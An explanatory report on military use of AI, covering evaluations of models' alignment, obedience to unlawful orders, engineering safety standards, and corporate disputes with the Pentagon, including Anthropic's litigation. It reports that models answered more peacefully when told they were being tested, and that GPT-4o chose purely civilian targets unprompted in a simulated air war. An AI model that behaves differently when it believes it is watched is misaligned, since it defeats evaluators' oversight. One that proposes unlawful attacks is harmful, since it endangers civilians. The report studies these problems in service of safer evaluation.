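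The biggest uncertainty is why the sentence made the models' answers more peaceful. It mentions both a test and human values, and the mention of human values strongly hints at the kind of answer the tester wants. A person given the same hint might also answer more peacefully. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of the different words. An obvious next step would be to add a sentence about a test of military effectiveness. If the models then became more willing to start a war, they would be responding more to the stated values than to being tested.

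Under either explanation, a model that passes a test labeled as a check on its values may respond differently to the same facts when a staff officer asks for a plan. Military evaluators should give the model the same task with and without the label, and treat a large difference between the answers as a failure.

### Obeying orders and refusing unlawful ones

Before evaluators can test a military model's alignment, they have to decide whose goals and limits it should follow. On one view, an aligned model does what the chain of command tells it. On another, it must also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must.

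Suppose a colonel orders a planning model to prepare a strike on a hospital where doctors are treating wounded enemy fighters. The order is clearly unlawful, because the law of armed conflict protects wounded fighters who have stopped fighting, and treating them doesn't make a hospital a target. A purely obedient model would choose the aircraft, the weapon and the time, and leave it to the colonel, a lawyer or the pilot to stop the attack. A model that refuses unlawful orders would decline, explain the rule and perhaps alert the legal office.

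Now suppose the colonel writes that the enemy is running a command post in the hospital's basement and has ignored a warning to leave. A hospital can lose its protection in this way, so the strike may be lawful if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The obedient model writes the plan as before. The decision is harder for the other model, because it can't check the colonel's claim. If it refuses every order that mentions a hospital, it will block some lawful attacks, but if it always accepts such claims, anyone could get it to plan an attack on a hospital by falsely reporting a command post there.

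Soldiers face the same problem. American courts presume that an order is lawful and excuse disobedience only if the order is clearly unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), which argues that this rule gives soldiers too little freedom to refuse. Under the rule, a soldier should refuse the colonel's first order and would normally obey the second. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider giving future machines a similar ability to refuse.

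The best argument for obedience is that voters choose the government that commands the army, while nobody elects the engineers who decide what a model will refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command accountable for AI and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of it. But the White House defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective", and by that definition a model that refuses to plan an attack on wounded patients isn't defying legitimate authority. The memorandum doesn't settle whether software may make that judgment.

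The best argument for refusal is that people sometimes stop atrocities by disobeying. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help villagers and challenged the officer in charge. An essay in War on the Rocks discusses whether a drone, which may be overhead instead on a future battlefield, could do what Thompson did. If obedient software replaces the people who might have objected, an army loses a check on atrocities.

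Soldiers are a more varied check on orders than software would be, because in a large unit some people will object to an order that others would accept. Identical copies of a model are likely to respond in the same way, so a phrase that gets an unlawful order past one copy could get it past all of them, and a mistaken refusal could hold up every unit at once.

Models are good at refusing openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests to break the law of armed conflict, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most refused more than 90%, and GPT-4o refused over 98%. Yet in Drinkall's simulated air war, GPT-4o sometimes chose purely civilian targets without being ordered to. Because a model that refuses unlawful orders can still propose unlawful attacks, evaluators have to test its proposals as well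 as its refusals.

It seems right for planning software to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Officers can still make a plan without the model, so a mistaken refusal usually only delays them. When an order is doubtful, the model could do the work but list its questions where the lawyer will see them, such as who confirmed the command post and when the warning went out. With a ship's missile defense system, however, hesitating for a few seconds could kill the crew, so people should settle the legal questions before they switch it on.

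### The case for older safety standards

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, think armed forces should not borrow these methods from AI companies at all. In military and nuclear engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming people and its surroundings, even when it does what its designers intended. They argue that AI companies have engaged in "safety revisionism" by replacing this definition with vaguer ideas about alignment and dangerous capabilities, which let undertested models be used in weapons and targeting in the name of safety.

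One of Khlaaf and West's examples is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular environment. Someone outside the engineering team sets the acceptable risk beforehand. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies use the same term for claims such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as such a catastrophe or how small the chance must be. They also object to general benchmarks, since aviation regulators don't approve a vehicle for doing well on a range of unrelated tasks.

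In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) similarly complains that the limits AI companies announce for military use focus on fully autonomous weapons, which draws attention away from the decision-support systems the companies are helping to build now.

The older methods could find dangers like those behind the Minab school strike. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with a disaster, such as a missile hitting a school, and work backward through everything that could cause it. They would soon reach an outdated database label, a note that one computer system couldn't pass to another, and a reviewer who assumed that somebody had checked. They wouldn't need to know how the language model works, and tests of the model alone would probably miss all three dangers.

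The older standards also say how often a system may fail. Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels, which engineers use for devices such as emergency shutoffs. The table adds roughly how many independent tests in a row a system would have to pass to give 95% confidence that it meets each level. (With no failures in *n* tests, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*.)

| Level | Failure rate must be below | Tests passed in a row |
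|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law of armed conflict in 8% of the relevant decisions in WARBENCH. That rate would put it in the lowest level at best, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 11.5%, would not reach any level. The comparison is loose because a shutoff valve and a military plan fail in very different ways, but it shows roughly how far these models fall short of what engineers normally require of a safety device.

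Engineers can apply such a standard to a general model only after narrowing its job, for example by counting how often it fails to flag a hospital in satellite images of one region. They can't give a single failure rate for a model that answers any question in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the questions. They would also have to repeat the count for each new model, which would be difficult under the Pentagon's plan to keep switching models. Khlaaf and West would reasonably reply that this is a reason to slow down.

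Other weaknesses of the older standards have nothing to do with haste. Chupilkin's models behaved better when they were told about a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a part such as a valve. Khlaaf and West treat much alignment research as speculative, yet it provides some of the few ways to detect this problem. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, also generally requires less rigorous checks on software when a person can intervene before it causes harm. That makes sense if the person reliably catches the software's mistakes. When a reviewer has 45 seconds per target, the software would need checks closer to those for a system that acts alone.

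Khlaaf and West are right that a good score on an AI company's tests can't show that a model is fit to choose targets. They are less convincing about who weakened the standards, because Hegseth's January strategy already put speed first, and a Pentagon with that priority could just as easily waive the older standards itself.

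## What happened when companies and staff limited military use

Some AI companies and their employees have tried to keep AI out of certain military work, by refusing to sell it or by writing limits into contracts. Supporters and opponents of working with militaries both cite what happened at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Such limits can change what a military does, which company it buys from, or only the wording of an agreement.

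### Google and Project Maven

The Maven system that American forces used in Iran began in April 2017 as Project Maven. The Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the project used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Google worked on it as a subcontractor, and many of its employees found out only in early 2018.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Project Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Managers replied that the software was for "non-offensive" uses, since it only flagged images for a person to review. That was accurate about the software but left out what the person might do next. On the night of the Baghdadi raid, the person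 called in an attack.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Executives told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that they had hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon, Microsoft and the weapons start-up Anduril also contributed. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

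Not all AI professionals shared the protesters' objections. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later surveyed 160 of them about working on Pentagon projects. About 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems. The sample was small, and the survey came before ChatGPT and before any army was known to use a language model in targeting, so it is weak evidence of opinion today.

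Opinion also depends on the kind of work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers and found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposition to work on military logistics. Someone thinking of logistics could easily have given CSET a neutral answer and still have signed the Google letter.

### Google's pledge

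A few days after giving up Maven, Google published AI principles in which it said it would not build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or technology for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The pledge had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. The Pentagon later canceled that contract and divided its successor among four companies in December 2022. Google was one of them, although its pledge was still in force.

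On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out any particular product. Ten months later, Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil.

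Under the pledge, Google itself decided what counted as a technology's main purpose. No outsider could enforce the pledge, and the company could withdraw all of it with a blog post. Google had also become less tolerant of employee protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

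In 2019, Microsoft staff asked the company not to supply augmented reality headsets to the US Army. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Six years later, Microsoft did withdraw services from a foreign military.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had ended the unit's access to some storage and AI services, because Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology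 for mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other Israeli contracts, including those for cybersecurity.

Microsoft found support for parts of the article in its own business records, such as how much storage the unit was using in the Netherlands. It did not read the unit's files, which its privacy commitments protect. A review in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's products to harm people, so the company needed journalists with sources inside the unit to discover a breach of its own terms. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them.

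The surveillance probably continued elsewhere. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Still, Microsoft could turn off a service that ran on its own computers. Under NSPM-11, a supplier to the American military would need the government's approval to do the same.

### Anthropic's two limits

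Two courts have examined Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the public knows much more about it than about the earlier cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains a largely undisputed history of the relationship.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it permitted uses including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

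Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. It couldn't see what Pentagon users asked Claude, and it couldn't change or shut off a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring system couldn't block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through Americans' phone records, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only from a leak, much as Microsoft did.

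In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, for different reasons. It objected to autonomous weapons because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough to control them, an objection that a better model could remove.

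In objecting to surveillance, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that AI made possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A person can follow only a few people through such data, but a model could combine it with other records and follow millions. More capable models would make this concern more serious.

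The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed about who could set the limits, and neither expected the Pentagon to cross them soon.

### The refusal and the blacklisting

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. Alternatively, he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national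 defense.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

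Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. The designation before the court wouldn't even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system.

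The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

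Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation. He emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The ruling in San Francisco

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and Congress requires companies to challenge designations under each law in a different court. On March 9 Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the other.

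The San Francisco case concerned a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect), and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

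Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The same contract limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the negotiations became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. Lin also saw a contradiction in the government threatening to force Anthropic to supply the military because the company was essential, then blacklisting it as a danger.

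The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. That was difficult to defend because Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. No company is known to have refused the clause quietly, so the government's claim can't be checked against a direct comparison. Lin did leave the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

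### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

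The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case No. 26-1049. The decision depended on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. That definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation for purposes such as denying its use. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", like the words around it, implied bad intentions.

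Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. On their reading, "manipulate" can mean to control skillfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to grant. Katsas's test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and he wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for.

Anthropic said it couldn't reach a model after delivery, which was a good answer to the fear of sudden sabotage. Katsas replied that the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and Anthropic would train its preferences into each one. At the oral argument in May, he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

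The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI. The two courts disagree most clearly on this claim. Both can be right about the definition of a supply chain risk, because they were applying different laws.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who work through deception. Henderson thought the law was never meant to reach a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic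 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her that the record of what Congress discussed fits the narrower reading better than the majority's dictionary-based one.

Katsas was right that the Pentagon can't go on using one version of Claude forever. But every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If honest refusals count as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to any of these companies, and a company's main protection would be the Pentagon's willingness not to. Henderson's reading also has a drawback, because the Pentagon could stop buying Claude directly but would have a harder time keeping it out of software that contractors sell to the military. The majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use.

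On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since the court denies nearly all such requests. As of late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

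### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI published excerpts that it said protected much the same limits as Anthropic's. It also said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

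Under the excerpt on weapons, OpenAI's system won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That adds little to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI argues that its contract preserves the rules as they stood when it signed. The excerpt mentions the January 2023 version of the directive, but the wording about human control has no date, so a court could read it as referring to the rules at signing or to the rules as later changed.

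The surveillance terms changed within days. The original excerpt referred to existing laws and ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this might still permit the use of data bought from brokers. On March 2, OpenAI announced an added clause that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new clause covers part of Amodei's concerns, though its effect depends heavily on how the Pentagon interprets "intentionally".

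OpenAI relies more on controlling how its models run. It supplies them only through the cloud, which makes it hard to put one inside a drone that may lose its connection. It also runs its own safety filters and involves employees with security clearances. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater", though he later apologized for the memo's tone. Anthropic's written limits were stricter than OpenAI's, but OpenAI may be more likely to notice a violation.

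According to The Information, Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 that lets the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the AI is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Less is public about xAI, the maker of Grok, which accepted the any-lawful-use standard in February, according to Axios.

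| Company | What the terms forbid | Who interprets them | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Disputed, with Anthropic expecting a say over exceptions | The Pentagon, since Anthropic could not see prompts |
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance, and directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Mostly the Pentagon, applying the law and its own policy | The Pentagon, and OpenAI to some extent through its filters and cleared staff |
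| Google | States that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance or weapons without appropriate oversight | The government, with no veto for Google | No outside check reported |
| xAI | Nothing known beyond the law | The government | No outside check reported |

These comparisons rest on excerpts, press reports and court records because none of the companies has published a complete classified contract. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on other contract records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Those records show that all four companies, including Anthropic, cooperate closely with the military, so the published limits are exceptions within a large amount of shared work.

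AI workers tried to influence these deals too. In February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin in San Francisco that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's deal. In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and news of Google's agreement came out the next day. Pichai had given way to a larger protest in 2018, when the Pentagon was a much less important customer for AI.

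### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. Katsas made the same point when he wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

A further practical argument against such limits is that commanders have to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer shouldn't have to make that call during a missile attack. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"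 and causing an operation to fail.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives a moderate version of the government's case. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thinks a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

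Anthropic replies that it never claimed such control. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's lawyer said at the oral argument that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

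Companies also have good reasons to tell customers what a product can't safely do. A drug company lists the conditions its drug shouldn't treat, and a military supplier has to give similar warnings to use the government contractor defense. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles such a warning because it rests on knowledge of how Claude fails. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way because it expresses a view about what the law should forbid, and an engineer's opinion on that counts no more than anyone else's.

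The Pentagon is right that no company should decide during a war whether a particular attack goes ahead. The democratic argument is weaker against limits both sides agree on beforehand. Elected leaders appointed the officials who signed the July 2025 agreement with Anthropic's two prohibitions in place, so accepting those limits was also an elected government's decision. The argument would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, because the companies would then be making policy for the whole country. But OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the any-lawful-use standard.

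If Congress, which is also elected, passed a law limiting AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, companies would no longer need to impose their own limits, and the Pentagon could hardly object that unelected executives had set the rule.

### What the limits changed

Pressure on OpenAI changed the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon, which accepted the new surveillance clause in three days. The public can't tell whether the clause has changed anything the Pentagon does.

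Google's withdrawal from Maven and Microsoft's from Unit 8200 changed the supplier, but both projects appear to have continued. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but no public evidence shows by how much, and the system was already operating in Somalia in December 2017. Google's pledge mostly affected which contracts the company competed for, and it stopped having that effect before Google formally withdrew it.

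Anthropic's prohibitions are the most likely to have changed how a military used AI, because they were in force for about two years on networks where Claude had little competition. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon says it never wanted the forbidden uses. The prohibitions also left much military work unrestricted, including Claude's reported role in choosing targets in Iran.

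On September 11, roughly seven months after the refusal, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, some of them tuned for military use. The Pentagon usually takes much longer to replace equipment. A supplier's limit therefore constrains the military most while it has no good substitute, and in 2026 that period was short.

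The government didn't give up Anthropic's technology entirely. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports in the San Francisco court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it that month.

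## Whether safety researchers make military AI less harmful by helping

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI agreed within days to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. A single researcher who turns down military work will usually have even less effect. Some AI safety researchers conclude that they would do more good by taking the work and making the systems safer. Others think their help would speed up the systems' deployment and get more people killed. Whether taking part is wrong regardless of the results is a separate question.

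### Palantir in 2024 and DARPA in 2026

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal in an online post that the company saw before publication. Hubinger argued that anyone who worries about AI catastrophes has to engage with the US government, and that trying to keep AI away from the government would fail. Hubinger wrote that using Claude to analyze intelligence seemed "definitely fine", and also worried about a kind of AI safety that requires a company to prevent every possible government misuse as well as a catastrophe.

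Some regular critics of Anthropic agreed. Others pointed out that if Claude's work was classified, Anthropic's staff couldn't check whether agencies kept to the terms. One asked what future event would change Hubinger's mind, and gave the example of a friendly dictator murdering union activists using a list that Claude helped compile.

The 2024 terms prohibited using Claude to design or use weapons, or for malicious cyber operations. One commenter expected Anthropic to allow weapons work if it became profitable enough, since a usage policy isn't a promise. By January 2026 the terms permitted offensive cyber operations, though no public evidence shows that profit was the reason for the change. Claude reportedly later helped choose targets in Iran. Hubinger had defended only intelligence analysis, so his post doesn't justify those later uses.

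The second dispute began in March 2026, when AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment team, invited researchers to apply to AICRAFT. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was funding the project. AE Studio would choose six researchers with risky, untested ideas and give each of them a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would work about four hours for $1,000, and the engineers would work at least 60 hours. The most promising ideas might get another three months.

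One opponent compared AICRAFT to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with greener drilling. The opponent thought that aligning AI with an army would make it more dangerous, and that AI should have firm moral principles of its own. Defenders replied that AICRAFT was basic science, in the same research category as grants from the civilian National Science Foundation. They also said that if alignment researchers stayed away, the Pentagon would build the same systems with fewer people who knew how to make them safe.

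AICRAFT itself was too small to matter much either way. Six teams working 60 hours each add up to about nine weeks of work for one engineer. AE Studio hoped that success would persuade the government to fund alignment on a much larger scale, and the two sides were really arguing about that prospect. There is little evidence so far. The ten latest items on AE Studio's *Media & writing* page, dated June to November 2026, include no results from AICRAFT.

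### If the Pentagon will build it anyway

Recent history supports the claim that militaries will build these systems without the researchers who object. Project Maven continued after Google left. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wanted armed forces to go slowly with AI, accepted in 2018 that governments had plenty of resources of their own and could hire companies less answerable than Google to the public or to their own engineers.

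But a refusal can delay a project without stopping it. People who replied to Hubinger disagreed about how long the delay might be. One expected the National Security Agency to build its own language models, while another thought bureaucracy and exclusive deals with older contractors could delay the military by two years or more. A long delay was plausible in 2024, when Claude had little competition on classified networks, but much less so in 2026, when OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace it.

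The claim that refusing changes nothing because someone else would take the job is also a weak reason to accept. If a researcher is that easy to replace, accepting changes little, because someone similar would have done the same safety work. A researcher who is hard to replace could make the system safer by joining, but could also help finish it sooner. Helping makes most sense where safety skills are scarce but the skills needed to build the system are common.

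Most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were vacant in early 2026, so a qualified applicant would probably not have displaced anyone. But several large companies are competing to sell the Pentagon targeting software, so an engineer who joins one of them to make its product a little safer has a much weaker case that the work would otherwise go undone.

### What insiders can change

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in introducing an interview with him. That policy, Directive 3000.09, is still in force, and no outside protest has had as lasting an effect on the Pentagon's rules. But the directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, and the update Trump has ordered may loosen it.

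Employees can also influence a company without writing any policy. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, an essay published during the dispute, argued that Anthropic couldn't give in because it might lose a very large share of its staff. If that is right, safety-minded employees made the company more likely to keep its limits because they were likely to leave if it didn't. Google employees who opposed classified work in April 2026 had no such effect. The threat of leaving works only if managers believe it and would struggle to replace the people who go.

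The usual objection is that insiders influence their employers less than their employers influence them. One reader told Hubinger that the post's conclusions happened to be the ones that wouldn't put a job at risk. That is not a reason to think the conclusions are false, and Hubinger had disclosed the job and said that the company saw the post before publication. But when employees clear their opinions with their employer, the public is less likely to hear from those who disagree. Classified work makes this worse, since an insider with second thoughts may be unable to explain them to anyone without a clearance.

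Capture can also happen gradually. Someone who agreed to work on intelligence analysis in 2024 might see cyber operations as a small extension, and target ranking as another. The question of what would change Hubinger's mind was therefore a good one, even if its tone was hostile. Researchers who take this work could write down beforehand which uses would make them quit, and give the list to a friend outside the organization.

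A similar argument followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, urged the career advice organization 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. A reply defended the safety roles because OpenAI might well build superhuman AI and would then need a good safety team. That is a reason to keep listing those roles, but not a job selling ChatGPT to the Pentagon.

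### Whether military money pays for alignment

AICRAFT's organizers argued that an army can't use AI that hides its objectives or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, and that the Pentagon therefore has to pay for alignment research. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* had already argued that alignment makes AI more efficient instead of being a burden. One of its examples is Shepherd, a small Meta model that criticizes other models' answers. Human graders and GPT-4 preferred Shepherd's criticisms to those of much larger models.

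Shepherd shows that checking a model's work can improve that work, but not that an army would pay for a model that refuses unlawful orders or is especially careful about foreign civilians. Militaries have a direct interest in better work and a weaker interest in these restraints.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a better case for public funding. It distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them. CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI. It thinks commercial competition leaves AI companies with too little reason to fund alignment research, and wants federal agencies, including DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to fund more of it. Because the National Science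 Foundation is a civilian agency, the government could pay for much of this research without involving the military.

The Pentagon's own buying rules suggest that it doesn't yet see trust as the main limit. The Department of War's January strategy uses speed in delivering the latest version and the "objectivity" of a model's answers, rather than reliability, as its two "primary" criteria for choosing models. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption and not by performance. That goes slightly too far, since the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact".

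In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This is more direct evidence against the idea that military demand for reliability drives alignment research, because a Pentagon with that demand should have welcomed the offer.

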